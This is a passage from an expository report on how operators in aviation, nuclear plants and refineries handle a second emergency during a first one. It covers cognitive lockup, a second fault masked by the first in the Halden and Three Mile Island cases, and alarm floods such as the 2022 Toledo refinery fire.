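The evidence about prior effort is more mixed. Schreuder and Mioch report that in Meij's study, people who had put in a lot of effort were more likely to stay with the first fire if they had nearly finished, but tended to abandon it if they still had far to go. Meij suspected that those who abandoned it felt short of time. Schreuder and Mioch's experiment does not support that explanation, and they offer no other.

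Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, give more direct support to the idea that spent effort keeps people going. They asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online whether they wanted to invest in imaginary projects by doing mental arithmetic. Some projects then required a second problem before they could pay off. People were more willing to do the arithmetic for a project they had already worked on than for a new one. When the second problem was hard, they were more likely to continue if the first had been hard too. Earlier studies of spent mental effort had disagreed, so it is useful that the result held in both experiments. But the participants had nothing urgent waiting elsewhere, so the experiments do not measure whether spent effort would keep people from responding to a second alarm.

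There is also some evidence that switching costs contribute to lockup. Meij found much less lockup when switching was obviously worthwhile, although some people still stayed. They seem to have wanted a large advantage before switching.

### The switching rule, worked through

Mioch and colleagues' model builds in the same preference, since a new task has to beat the current one by more than a switching cost. They calculate the cost as

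switching cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time the current task needs divided by the time available for it, and it counts as zero below 0.75.

Suppose an operator is repairing a cooling pump, with a priority of 5, when the pressure in a separate tank begins to rise. The tank has a priority of 6, which grows by 0.1 each second it waits. The starting cost is 1. These numbers are invented, but the steps follow the model.

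- **Plenty of time.** The pump needs 40 seconds and the operator has 100. Time pressure is 0.4, which counts as zero. With two active goals, the switching cost is 2, so the tank needs a priority above 7. The operator turns to it after just over 10 seconds.
- **No time to spare.** The pump needs 40 seconds and the operator has exactly 40. Time pressure is now 1 and the switching cost is 3. The tank has to wait for just over 20 seconds.
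- **More to do.** Two unimportant jobs also need attention, which makes four active goals. The switching cost rises to 5, and the tank would need a priority above 10. It would not reach that before the 40 seconds were up, so the operator finishes the pump first.

The experiments support the general rule better than they support the formula for the cost. The formula includes time pressure, but Schreuder and Mioch found that it had no effect, a year after Mioch and colleagues published the model. In the model, a longer list of goals makes switching less likely, but Grootjen's crews, who had many tasks at once, switched too much. The formula also leaves out how close a task is to completion, which had the largest effect in the fire-fighting experiment. A designer who wants to use the model should probably add a term for closeness to completion and treat the terms for time pressure and number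 of goals as guesses.

### When staying is the right choice

An operator who finishes one job before starting another is not necessarily making a mistake. Leaving a valve half closed may be more dangerous than a slow leak elsewhere. The scoring in Schreuder and Mioch's experiment makes it possible to calculate when staying with the current fire would have earned more points. A participant won 1 point for putting out a normal fire and 3 for an urgent one, and lost the same number if the fire burned down.

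When time pressure was high and the normal fire was nearly out, anyone who switched would lose the normal fire and earn 3 − 1 = 2 points. Anyone who stayed would earn 4 points if there was still time for the urgent fire and −2 if there was not. If *p* is the chance of being in time, staying is worth an average of 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2 points, which exceeds 2 only when *p* is greater than two thirds. The researchers had set the deadlines so that nobody could save both fires by staying, but the participants did not know that. Only the highest scorer won the €20 prize, which may also have encouraged people to gamble.

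When time pressure was low, participants had no such reason to stay with the normal fire, because they could put out the urgent one, return and collect all 4 points. Yet they stayed about as often as under high pressure. If they had mainly been gambling on saving both fires, they should have stayed less often when switching could save both. So a calculated gamble probably does not explain most of the lockup in this experiment.

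Real operators don't have points, but they can often estimate times. Staying is safe if the time to finish the current job, plus the time to deal with the second problem, is less than the time until the second problem does serious harm. Suppose a crew needs two minutes to finish the first job and five to fix the second problem, which will start to do serious harm in ten. The crew can stay, with three minutes to spare. But if the first job takes six minutes, the crew will fix the second problem a minute too late. So it should decide at the start to leave the first job after five minutes at most, even if the job isn't finished.

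The crew of flight 173 had the figures to set such a deadline. When the captain read out the fuel gauge, there was enough fuel for roughly 23 minutes at the current rate of use. The crew could have subtracted the approach time and a safety margin to decide when to turn for the airport. The calculation is harder when nobody knows how fast the second problem will grow. In that case, a quick step to stabilise it, like the one Kerstholt's students ignored, may be better than either staying with the first problem or switching fully to the second.

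Grootjen's result is a reason not to simply tell crews to switch sooner, since people who are already overloaded may jump between problems and finish none of them. Before training crews to switch sooner, an instructor should find out whether they are staying too long on one problem or switching too much.

### Pilots who carry on with a landing

Landing comes at the end of a long task, so if being close to finishing encourages lockup, pilots should be vulnerable then. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) reviews this possibility. Approach and landing account for 49% of fatal accidents in commercial aviation. Before many of these accidents, the aircraft was too fast, too high or otherwise out of position, and the crew continued when they could have climbed away to try again (a go-around).

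Lockup may explain some of these landings, but the decision to continue does not prove it. The crew may not have noticed that the approach was unstable, or may have thought they could still correct it. Singh also describes a clearer case, a scenario from HUMAN, a European project that modelled pilots' errors. A pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognises the failure but goes on watching the storm for a while before dealing with the engine. This is lockup in the strict sense, although the scenario illustrates a model and does not show how often real pilots do this.

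Singh recommends that airlines practise go-arounds regularly and describe them as routine, so that crews don't feel they have failed by abandoning a landing. This fits the evidence on completion, because it changes what counts as finishing the job. Singh also recommends mindfulness training and alerts from AI systems, but the evidence for these is weaker. It comes mainly from studies of attention and stress in other settings, not from trials with overlapping emergencies. The review is also worth checking against the original experiments. In one passage, Singh says Schreuder and Mioch found more lockup under time pressure, but elsewhere he correctly reports that time pressure alone had no significant effect.

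### Whether the labels explain anything

An investigator who writes that a crew crashed "because of cognitive lockup" has only renamed the failure if the sole evidence of lockup is that the crew failed to switch tasks. In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection to popular terms in accident research, mainly "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" (losing track of what is going on). They argued that people who use such terms replace one broad label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. No evidence could then count against the explanation, because any bad outcome would seem to confirm it.

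The objection applies to lockup as well. De Boer (2012), in *Seneca's Error*, lists several names researchers have given to behaviour that, in hindsight, does not fit the facts of the situation, including fixation, change blindness, sticking to plans and cognitive lockup. Change blindness is a failure to see that something has changed, but a person who sticks to a plan may have seen the change. De Boer also points out that many case studies discuss such persistence only in connection with errors. They would probably leave out a crew that persisted in much the same way, ignored a distraction and landed safely.

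Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation in a 2008 reply. They argued that researchers can measure these states separately from performance and use them to predict it. The terms are also useful in practice, because a person with too much work needs different help from one who trusts a machine too much.

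This is a good defence of the term "lockup" when someone has separately measured whether people noticed the second danger. In Meij's experiment, a click showed that people had detected the second fire. Schreuder and Mioch's experiment also supports the term reasonably well, since they predicted that people who had nearly finished would stay more often. But lockup is a poor explanation for an accident when nobody knows what the crew had noticed. Singh, citing an earlier analysis by Johnston, accepts that flight 401 may be a better example of distraction and failure to detect a problem than of lockup, and calls for studies that distinguish lockup from fixation.

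Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), discuss a similar circular argument. Researchers may call a display "compelling" because pilots do not look away from it, and then say that pilots do not look away because it is compelling. To avoid this, they define the relevant features of the display beforehand, without reference to how pilots behave. An investigator studying lockup can likewise write down, before a drill, what would count as noticing the second fault and what would count as postponing it.

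### Finding out which failure occurred

Iani and Wickens scored noticing and acting separately. Forty pilots flew a simulated approach while a storm on their map changed direction. Half followed a tunnel drawn on the flight display, a version of the highway-in-the-sky displays in the pooled studies. The rest followed written heading and altitude commands. For half of each group, a controller also mentioned the storm by radio. The pilots then chose between a short route and a longer one that avoided the weather, and afterwards said whether they had noticed the change. The researchers did not count pilots who noticed the weather only after the radio call.

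| Display and warning | Noticed the change | Chose the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, map only | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Tunnel, map and radio call | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Written commands, map only | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Written commands, map and radio call | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

In the third row, two pilots took the longer route although nobody reported noticing the change. They may have noticed it and forgotten, or preferred that route for another reason. People's actions and later memories are both unreliable guides to what they noticed.

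Pilots with the tunnel noticed more, whereas in the pooled studies pilots with such displays missed more events outside the window. The storm was on a map in the corner of the same display. The tunnel also made flying far easier, with an average error of 15 metres compared with 203 without it, so these pilots may have had more attention to spare.

Choosing the short route was not a mistake for half the pilots, because their storm was moderate and would not have crossed their path. For the others, the storm was severe, and the radio call told them to take the alternative approach. Eight of the ten who received that call did so. The other two may have missed the call or decided not to follow it, and their choice of route doesn't show which.

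An investigator running a drill can collect better evidence while the crew is working.

**Gaze records** are most useful when they show that nobody looked. If the second danger was visible only on one display and no one looked at it, the crew did not decide to postpone dealing with it. Looking at a danger is weaker evidence of noticing it, since many of the radiologists who failed to report the gorilla had looked straight at it. Several looks at a rising pressure gauge, each followed by a return to the first job, suggest that the operator knew about the problem and was putting it off. Gaze is also weak evidence of whether an operator heard an alarm, although a glance at the alarm panel just after a tone shows that the operator probably did.

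**Questions asked during the task** show more directly what the operator knows. The instructor can pause the simulator, hide the displays and ask what the tank pressure is, which way it is moving and what the operator plans to do about it. The last question matters because someone who is postponing a problem can usually say so. But asking about the tank also draws attention to it, so the instructor should ask about several systems and should not count anything the operator notices after the pause as an unaided detection.

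**Logs of acknowledged alarms** are often the only one of these records to survive from a real emergency. They show when somebody pressed a button, but if ten minutes then pass without action, the operator may have postponed the problem or silenced the alarm without reading it. A log is more informative if the operator has to select the particular alarm, as Meij's participants had to click on a particular fire. A control room could also provide a "deal with later" button with a timer, which would record the decision and remind the operator of it.

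Together, these records separate failures that look identical in a miss rate:

| What the records show | Most likely failure |
|---|---|
| No look at the display, and no correct answer when asked | The operator did not see the signal |
| A look, but no correct answer | The operator looked without noticing |
| Alarm acknowledged, but no correct answer | The operator silenced it without taking it in |
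| Correct reading, but the operator blames the first fault | The operator misunderstood the signal |
| Correct reading and cause, but the operator thinks it can safely wait | The operator misjudged the urgency |
| Correct reading, cause and urgency, but no action | The operator put it off |

The last two rows can be hard to separate, because people who want to finish a job may persuade themselves that the other problem can wait. Investigators have a better chance of telling them apart if they ask how many minutes the operator thought the problem could wait and compare the answer with the actual deadline. The fourth row is a different problem, because the operator has seen the reading and may be responding sensibly to the wrong fault.

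## Recognising a second fault that looks like part of the first

Masking occurs when the signs of a second fault look like effects of the first, and it can delay even a well-trained crew in recognising the second fault. The most useful measurements of that delay come from a nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway, where researchers used a broken steam pipe to mask the signs of a leaking tube.

### How a steam-line break hides a ruptured tube

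In a pressurised water reactor, water flows through the core under high pressure and picks up heat. It then passes through thousands of thin tubes inside vessels called steam generators. Separate water around the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. In normal operation, only the water inside the tubes is radioactive.

If a steam generator tube ruptures, reactor water leaks into the steam side. The reactor loses pressure, the water level in the damaged generator rises, and detectors on the steam side pick up radiation. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and shut it off before it overfills, because an overfilled generator can force open a relief valve and release more radioactivity.

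Now suppose that a main steam pipe breaks at almost the same moment.

1. Steam rushes out of the break, which cools the reactor water quickly. Water shrinks as it cools, so the reactor pressure drops. The leaking tube lowers the pressure too, but the crew already has a reason for the drop.
2. Valves close automatically to seal off the steam lines. The radiation detectors in those lines can then no longer reveal the leak.
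3. The crew pumps water into the steam generators. The level in the damaged one rises faster than in the others, which could simply mean that it is getting too much water.
4. The crew checks for radiation, the usual sign of a ruptured tube, and finds none.

The Halden researchers also disabled the other radiation readings on the steam side. The best remaining clue was the water level in one steam generator, which could keep rising after a crew had stopped feeding it water.

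### The plain and the complex scenario

*International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes how 14 crews handled this combination. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. The study was mainly meant to check those methods against real crews, but the crews' results are also useful in themselves.

Each crew had three licensed operators. They all came from the same plant and had worked in nuclear power for 21 years on average. Every crew handled both a plain tube rupture and the complex version with the steam-line break, without knowing beforehand what would go wrong. The operators practised tube ruptures about twice a year, but not in this combination.

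| | Plain tube rupture | Tube rupture with steam-line break |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for isolating the leaking steam generator | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews that were late | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Fastest and slowest crew | 10 and 21 minutes | 20 and 45 minutes |
| Median time | 15 minutes | about 26 minutes |
| Average time from starting the emergency procedure to switching to the tube-rupture procedure | 7 minutes | almost 21 minutes |
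| Average time to isolate the generator after that | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Seven crews were late only in the complex version and one was late only in the plain version. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the counts alone leave some doubt. But all 14 crews took longer in the complex version, which leaves very little doubt.

The 50% miss rate depends on the time limit, which the researchers based on how quickly trainers expect crews to work. Only three crews would have missed a 30-minute limit, but nearly all would have missed the 20-minute limit used in the plain version. Meeting the limit did not guarantee a good result. One crew isolated the generator after 21 minutes, but by then one of the generator's level gauges already read 100%.

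*The International HRA Empirical Study*, the summary report that the NRC published in 2014, reports that all the crews eventually found the ruptured tube, so masking only delayed them. Whether a delay of ten or fifteen minutes matters depends on how fast the hidden fault does harm.

### Where the time went

The crews spent nearly all the extra time recognising the leak and deciding to act on it. Once they had switched to the tube-rupture procedure, they needed only about one minute more than in the plain version.

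The main emergency procedure made the decision harder because its step for finding a ruptured tube uses only radiation as a sign. In the plain version, all 14 crews switched procedures at that step. In the complex version, 12 of the 14 eventually switched because of the water level, most of them without an instruction to do so. Lois and colleagues report that many crews knew the level in one generator was diverging from the others, and several said so aloud. But they treated the missing radiation as evidence against a ruptured tube. Few if any realised that the closed steam lines would have hidden the radiation.

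Some crews found another explanation for the water. One decided that a feedwater pipe was leaking and sent someone to look for the leak. Another heard from a colleague in the turbine building that the steam there was clearing, and concluded that it had isolated the broken steam pipe. That was a reasonable reading of the report, but it did not explain the rising water.

Other crews seem to have suspected a ruptured tube but wanted a procedure that allowed them to act on it, so they searched other documents for a rule that would send them to the right page. Lois and colleagues take this search as a sign that the crews had already diagnosed the leak. If so, some of the seven late crews did not understand the signal, while others understood it but lacked the authority or confidence to depart from the written procedure. Training in how to interpret water levels would help the first group. The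 second group needed a procedure that let them treat a rising level as sufficient grounds to act.

### What the quicker crews did differently

The researchers studied in detail the three fastest and three slowest crews in the complex version. One fast crew shut off all feedwater to the suspect steam generator to test whether feedwater was causing the rise. Such a test is probably the best habit to copy, because it produces a sign that the steam-line break cannot explain. In another fast crew, the supervisor kept an overview, stepped in when the work stalled and made a decision.

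The slow crews had more trouble reaching a conclusion. They held meetings with no clear structure or outcome, and one crew spent ten minutes on a single step of the procedure. The crew that suspected a leaking feedwater pipe had decided early that the fault was in the steam and feedwater system. It then interpreted new readings to fit that view and did not review its reasoning when it changed procedures.

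These differences are plausible, but comparing the three fastest crews with the three slowest is not enough to establish them. Lois and colleagues also warn that the second-fastest crew resembled the slow crews in many respects. A supervisor who takes over can speed up a wrong diagnosis as much as a correct one, and leaves fewer people free to check the diagnosis.

Careful reading of the procedures does not explain the results either. Six crews opened the procedure for stopping the emergency injection of water into the reactor, which is the wrong one for a ruptured tube. It has a page at the back with an instruction to switch to the tube-rupture procedure if the level in a steam generator is rising. Two crews read that page carefully and switched, but one of them was late. The other four had to go back to the main procedure, and two of those were on time.

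The only crew that was late in the plain version was slow because it held a meeting before changing procedures and checked everything in detail. In the complex version, the same crew finished with 23 seconds to spare. Cutting such meetings to save time in familiar emergencies might remove the checks that help in unfamiliar ones.

### When an instrument gives false reassurance

A later part of the complex scenario tested how far one wrong reading can hide a fault. The crews briefly opened a relief valve to lower the reactor pressure, then closed it. The simulator left the valve slightly open, letting through about 6% of its full flow. The control panel showed "closed" to seven crews and "open" to the other seven. The crews had five minutes to order a backup valve shut.

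All seven crews that saw "closed" missed the limit, and none of the seven that saw "open" did. If the researchers assigned the crews at random, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the 100% miss rate is not a fair measure of the crews' attention, because clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes were up. The next check in the procedure was whether the reactor pressure was rising, and for five of the six crews on which the NRC summary gives this detail, it was rising or at least stable, as it should have been.

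The recent use of the relief valve may also have made a leak harder to notice. Steam from the valve collects in a tank, so a crew that has just opened the valve expects the tank to be warmer and fuller than usual. A small leak would produce the same signs, and the crew could tell the difference only when those signs failed to settle down.

The study also included a loss of feedwater, in which the steam generators slowly boil dry. If the crew cannot restore the water supply, it has to cool the core directly by injecting water and releasing it through the relief valves. Under the procedure, the crew starts this when the level falls below 12% in two of the three generators. In the complex version, two of the three gauges were faulty and never read below 12%. Because of simulator problems, only ten runs were usable.

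In the plain version, all ten crews started the direct cooling before the generators were empty. With the faulty gauges, three did and seven did not. Two of the three had accidentally raised the reactor pressure, which is the other condition for starting the cooling. Only the third started it in time because it had worked out that the gauges were wrong.

Two of the seven late crews had suspected the gauges but were working hard to restore the water supply. In one of them, the operators doubted the readings but the supervisor disagreed. Three others read only the current values, without displaying the trend over time. The remaining two had the trends on screen but were too absorbed in the procedure to react. Once the generators were empty, the false readings showed as flat lines at different heights, which made the fault easier to recognise. All seven crews then started the cooling within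 25 minutes, the estimated time before core damage, though one had only a minute left.

The study shows that experienced, well-trained people can lose a lot of time when an instrument they rely on is missing or wrong. It can't establish how often masking will delay crews in general, because the conditions were harsher than in most real emergencies. The researchers had chosen the faults to cause difficulty, and the crews lacked the turbine operator who would normally share the work. The crews were also using computer screens instead of their own plant's panels, with only about a day of training on them.

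### Evidence that skilled crews do notice

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, a 1994 study by Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis, gives more encouraging evidence. The researchers observed up to 11 crews from each of two nuclear plants in training simulators, for a total of 38 runs. In one emergency, reactor water leaked into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The researchers designed both emergencies so that the written procedures did not fully cover them.

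They recorded cases in which crews worked out what was happening and planned a response that the procedures did not provide. This is good evidence that operators in a highly scripted job do more than follow the script. But the cases do not show how often crews succeed, and not all of them involved one fault hiding another. In the Halden study, crews also used their own knowledge of the plant to find the ruptured tube when the procedure did not lead them to it. Based on the two studies, a planner can expect a skilled crew to notice a second fault eventually, but should not assume that it will do so within a tight deadline.

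A crew may also keep a plant safe without identifying the hidden fault. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, gave two licensed operators a series of simulated accidents in which some instruments falsely showed normal conditions. The reactor core had enough cooling throughout, partly because automatic safety systems activated. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit their own actions, and joked that one scenario could be a cyber-attack. They said their job was to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis normally came later.

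This was a pilot study with a single crew, so it provides almost no evidence of how often such an approach works. It does suggest that a crew can manage without a diagnosis if its procedures protect the *critical safety functions*, the short list of conditions that must hold whatever has gone wrong. The operators also said that one scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island, the accident on which Adams and colleagues had based their stuck relief valve scenario.

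### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. This was the primary event, and the crew knew how to handle it. The presidential commission's 1979 report on the accident described two other problems. The crew missed them in different ways, though they are often told as one story of operators overwhelmed by more than a hundred alarms.

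When the feedwater stopped, the reactor pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and reactor water began to escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

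The operators had other evidence that the valve was open. The recorded temperature of the pipe leading from it reached 285°F, and the plant's emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor knew that the valve had just opened, so he expected the pipe to be hot and to take a while to cool. The water level was also rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls reactor pressure, so the operators wrongly thought that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They closed the backup valve after more than two hours. According to one operator's testimony, a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. By then the reactor had lost a great deal of water, and the core was badly damaged.

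The backup feedwater pumps started automatically, and an operator saw them running. He did not notice that closed valves on both lines from the pumps were keeping water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one, and the commission could not establish why the operator missed the other. The crew took the running pumps as a sign that the backup supply was working. About eight minutes into the accident, an operator checked the valves, found them closed and opened them.

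The commission concluded that the eight minutes without backup feedwater added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The stuck relief valve caused the serious damage. It was also the better example of masking, since the crew had seen the high temperature and explained it as an effect of something they already knew about. They missed the closed valves mainly because they didn't see a signal. Moving the tag would have uncovered one of the lights, but rearranging the panel would not have helped the supervisor judge how long the pipe should stay hot.

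The two faults also had different origins. The stuck valve, which destroyed the reactor, was a consequence of the primary event, because it would not have opened if the feedwater had kept flowing. The closed valves were probably a coincidence, since workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. A planner who looked only for consequences, or only for coincidences, would have missed one of the dangers.

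### A test for masking before an emergency

Masking depends on what a crew expects, so planners can look for it in advance. For each major emergency, they list the signs that operators will expect to see. They then identify the other serious faults that would produce only signs on that list. Operators could not recognise such a fault from the normal displays.

The Halden scenario shows how the comparison works.

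| Sign | Would the steam-line break explain it? | Would a ruptured tube cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure falls | Yes | Yes |
| Water level rises in one steam generator | Possibly, if it is getting more feedwater | Yes |
| Level keeps rising after the crew stops feedwater to that generator | No | Yes |
| Radiation appears on the steam side | No | Yes, if the detectors can measure it |

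Only the signs in the last two rows can distinguish the two faults. The planners should then assume that each of these signs is missing in turn, and check whether the crew could still tell the faults apart. Without the radiation sign, the crew has only the water level, which is of little use until they stop the feedwater. A procedure that relies only on radiation fails this check, and the planners can see that without running a simulator.

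Planners should consider how the response to a fault affects the instruments. The automatic closing of the steam lines is a sensible reaction to a broken steam pipe, but it also disables the radiation detectors in those lines. Planners could mark every instrument that an automatic action or a procedure makes unreliable, and add a warning where operators will use the reading. A warning such as "no radiation reading does not rule out a ruptured tube when the steam lines are closed" would have addressed the mistake that most of the Halden crews made.

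The list should also give the expected size and duration of each effect. At Three Mile Island, the entry "hot pipe after the relief valve opens" would have been correct, but it would have supported the supervisor's mistake. A more useful entry would give the expected temperature and the number of minutes before it should fall, both of which engineers can calculate or measure in advance. An operator can then set a timer and treat a pipe that is still hot when it goes off as a new problem.

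A plant with 20 major emergencies and 20 serious faults has up to 400 pairs to compare, so planners could start with the faults that do the most harm in the shortest time and those that the emergency or the response makes more likely. They will still overlook some pairs, because they can compare only faults they have thought of. The Halden results suggest that making these comparisons would be worthwhile, but they do not measure how many late diagnoses it would prevent.

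Sometimes the comparison will reveal no distinguishing sign. Getting one then requires a new instrument or an action such as taking a water sample or briefly stopping a flow. The action must be safe during the emergency, and someone must have time to carry it out and watch the result.

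## Keeping alarms readable when hundreds sound at once

A sign that distinguishes two faults is of little use to an operator who can't pick it out from hundreds of others. An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them, commonly defined by engineers as more than 10 in 10 minutes. On 20 September 2022, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced an alarm flood for nearly 12 hours before a fire killed two of their colleagues.

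### The Toledo refinery fire

The day's first emergency was a leak of naphtha, a flammable liquid that refineries make from crude oil. The operators shut down the leaking unit but kept the crude oil tower upstream of it running and spent the day trying to steady it. By evening, a drum that collected naphtha from the tower was close to overfilling. An operator made room by opening a valve to a gas plant that should have been out of service. Naphtha filled a second tower there, spilled into a bypass pipe and ran into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces. The response to the first problem had caused this overflow, which was the secondary anomaly. The times below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

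| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 | An operator opens the valve to the gas plant. |
| 5:53 | Two high-level alarms sound for the gas-plant tower. |
| 6:06 | An operator "shelves" both alarms, which removes them from the active list for a time. |
| 6:09 | Naphtha begins to enter the fuel gas drum. |
| 6:10 | The drum's high-level alarm sounds. |
| 6:16 or 6:17 | An operator radios the outside workers to check the drum, and they start draining it. |
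| 6:20 | A furnace gives off black smoke because naphtha has reached it. |
| 6:30 | A gas detector near the drum passes its alarm limit. A horn sounds outside but not in the control room. |
| 6:38 | Two workers open a maintenance valve and release naphtha onto the ground. |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites. |
| 7:04 | An operator closes the valve to the gas plant. |

The console that covered these units received 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of about 52 every ten minutes, or five times the usual threshold. In the night shift's worst ten minutes there were 281, about one every two seconds. One high-pressure alarm on the crude tower sounded for roughly eight hours. It was accurate, but the operators could have learned nothing new from it after the first few minutes.

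An operator noticed the drum's high-level alarm, which had a high priority and its own colour, and radioed six or seven minutes after it sounded. In that time, 55 alarms arrived. The more serious failure was that staff did not understand what was happening. The shift supervisor and other workers outside thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas. The two men who died may have thought so too, since they wore breathing apparatus that a colleague had told them to put on because the amine mixture can give off toxic gas. Nobody outside knew that the control room had sent naphtha to the gas plant, and the control room staff did not connect the full drum with the open valve until after the fire.

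The Board found that the flood of alarms caused delays and errors, and that operators with fewer alarms might have traced the naphtha and closed the valve. It also blamed the lack of written instructions for a high level in the fuel gas drum and the lack of an automatic shut-off to close the naphtha valve when the gas-plant tower got too full. Without the instructions, nobody had told the operators to find the source before sending people to drain the drum. A design team may have deleted such a shut-off from the plans in 2016. In 2019, naphtha had taken the same route into the drum, and the operators had closed the valve before it reached the furnaces, but the refinery added no automatic protection afterwards.

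The best evidence against the alarm system is an alarm labelled "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum". It pointed to the source of the naphtha and sounded more often than any other alarm in the last 75 minutes, including 22 times in a single minute. The investigators found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it. Somebody might well have acted if fewer alarms had been sounding. But an automatic shut-off would have been more dependable, because it would have stopped the naphtha even if nobody had understood where it came from.

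### Where the limit of 10 comes from

The process industries had known about alarm floods for decades. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid filled one vessel after another until a pipe broke about five hours later. The explosion that followed injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before it, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about 250 in 10 minutes, which is close to the worst rate at Toledo.

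Most of the industry's limits now come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British-based association of companies that own industrial plants, and from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. The Board also quotes the ASM Consortium, an industry group that studies abnormal situations.

| Alarms in 10 minutes after an upset | Guidance |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | A flood, according to ISA-18.2 and the ASM Consortium |
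| 20 to 100 | "Hard to cope with", according to EEMUA |
| More than 50 | The plant should assess the effect on operators, according to the ASM Consortium |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and very likely to make operators stop using the alarm system, according to EEMUA |

Alarm floods can be worse in nuclear plants. Stanton et al.'s *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident, which is at least 50 times the flood threshold.

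The ASM Consortium bases the figure of 10 on the claim that people can analyse and react to no more than about 10 alarms in 10 minutes. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes a test that gives this claim some support. Students performed almost equally well at every rate from 1 to 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and significantly worse at 20. David Strobhar, the engineer who presented the results, thought they contradicted EEMUA's view that 10 in 10 minutes is "very likely to be unacceptable", but they could both be right, because EEMUA is referring to a rate that continues for hours during normal running.

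The limit is still a rough one for someone handling an emergency. Ten alarms in 10 minutes leave a minute for each if the operator has nothing else to do, but only 15 seconds for each if the primary event takes up three quarters of the operator's time. A planner concerned about a second danger should therefore treat 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a maximum rather than a comfortable workload.

The period over which a plant averages its alarm figures also matters. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target and still have a seven-hour flood during one shift every month. In January and February 2022, the Toledo console was in flood for 0.3% of the time or less. Its 12-hour flood in September would have missed the monthly target, but a monthly average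 can't help an operator while a flood is happening.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, covering their number, length, alarm count and peak rate. The Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intended to do this and had supplied a plan and a timetable, but the recommendation was still open on 13 May 2025. Managers who want to write limits into a contract should check the latest editions of both documents. They can also set their own peak limit without waiting for ISA.

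### Removing the repeats

Many of the alarms in the Toledo flood were repeats. The console received 765 alarms between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., but they came from only 203 different signals, and the six most frequent signals accounted for 47% of the total.

Two ordinary settings reduce repeated alarms. A *deadband* keeps an alarm on until the reading has moved well back inside the limit. If a high-level alarm starts at 70% and clears only below 65%, a level that wobbles between 69% and 71% sets it off once instead of every few seconds. A *delay* makes the system wait, perhaps ten seconds, before starting or clearing an alarm. The Board concluded that fuller use of these settings would have made the flood of alarms more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha.

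The first half of that conclusion is safe, but the second is less certain. If each of the 203 signals had sounded only once, the rate would have fallen from 102 alarms in 10 minutes to 27, which is much better but still a flood. Even so, these settings should come first, because they do almost nothing to hide a second fault. The main risk is that a delay longer than the warning would keep it from sounding.

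### Priorities and groups

Designers usually give each alarm a priority so that operators can deal with the most important ones first. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the mix that EEMUA and ISA suggest: 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low. At Toledo's average rate, that would mean two or three high-priority alarms in 10 minutes, which an operator could handle. At the peak rate it would mean 14, which would be a flood even without the lower-priority alarms.

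Alarm priorities make a second fault easier to notice if it sets off a high-priority alarm while the first event is producing mostly low-priority ones, but harder to notice if the designer ranked its alarm by what the signal means in normal operation. For example, the rising water level that led most of the Halden crews to the ruptured tube might have been a minor matter in another situation. Designers should check the priority of every signal that might be the only sign of a masked fault.

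The arrangement of alarms on the screen also affects performance. In the student experiment, grouping the alarms by priority improved performance by about 40% when 20 arrived in 10 minutes. Designers can instead group alarms by plant system and function. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* reviews tests in which 15 licensed operators did better with this grouping. It should help operators notice a fault in an unrelated system, because the alarm appears in an otherwise quiet part of the panel.

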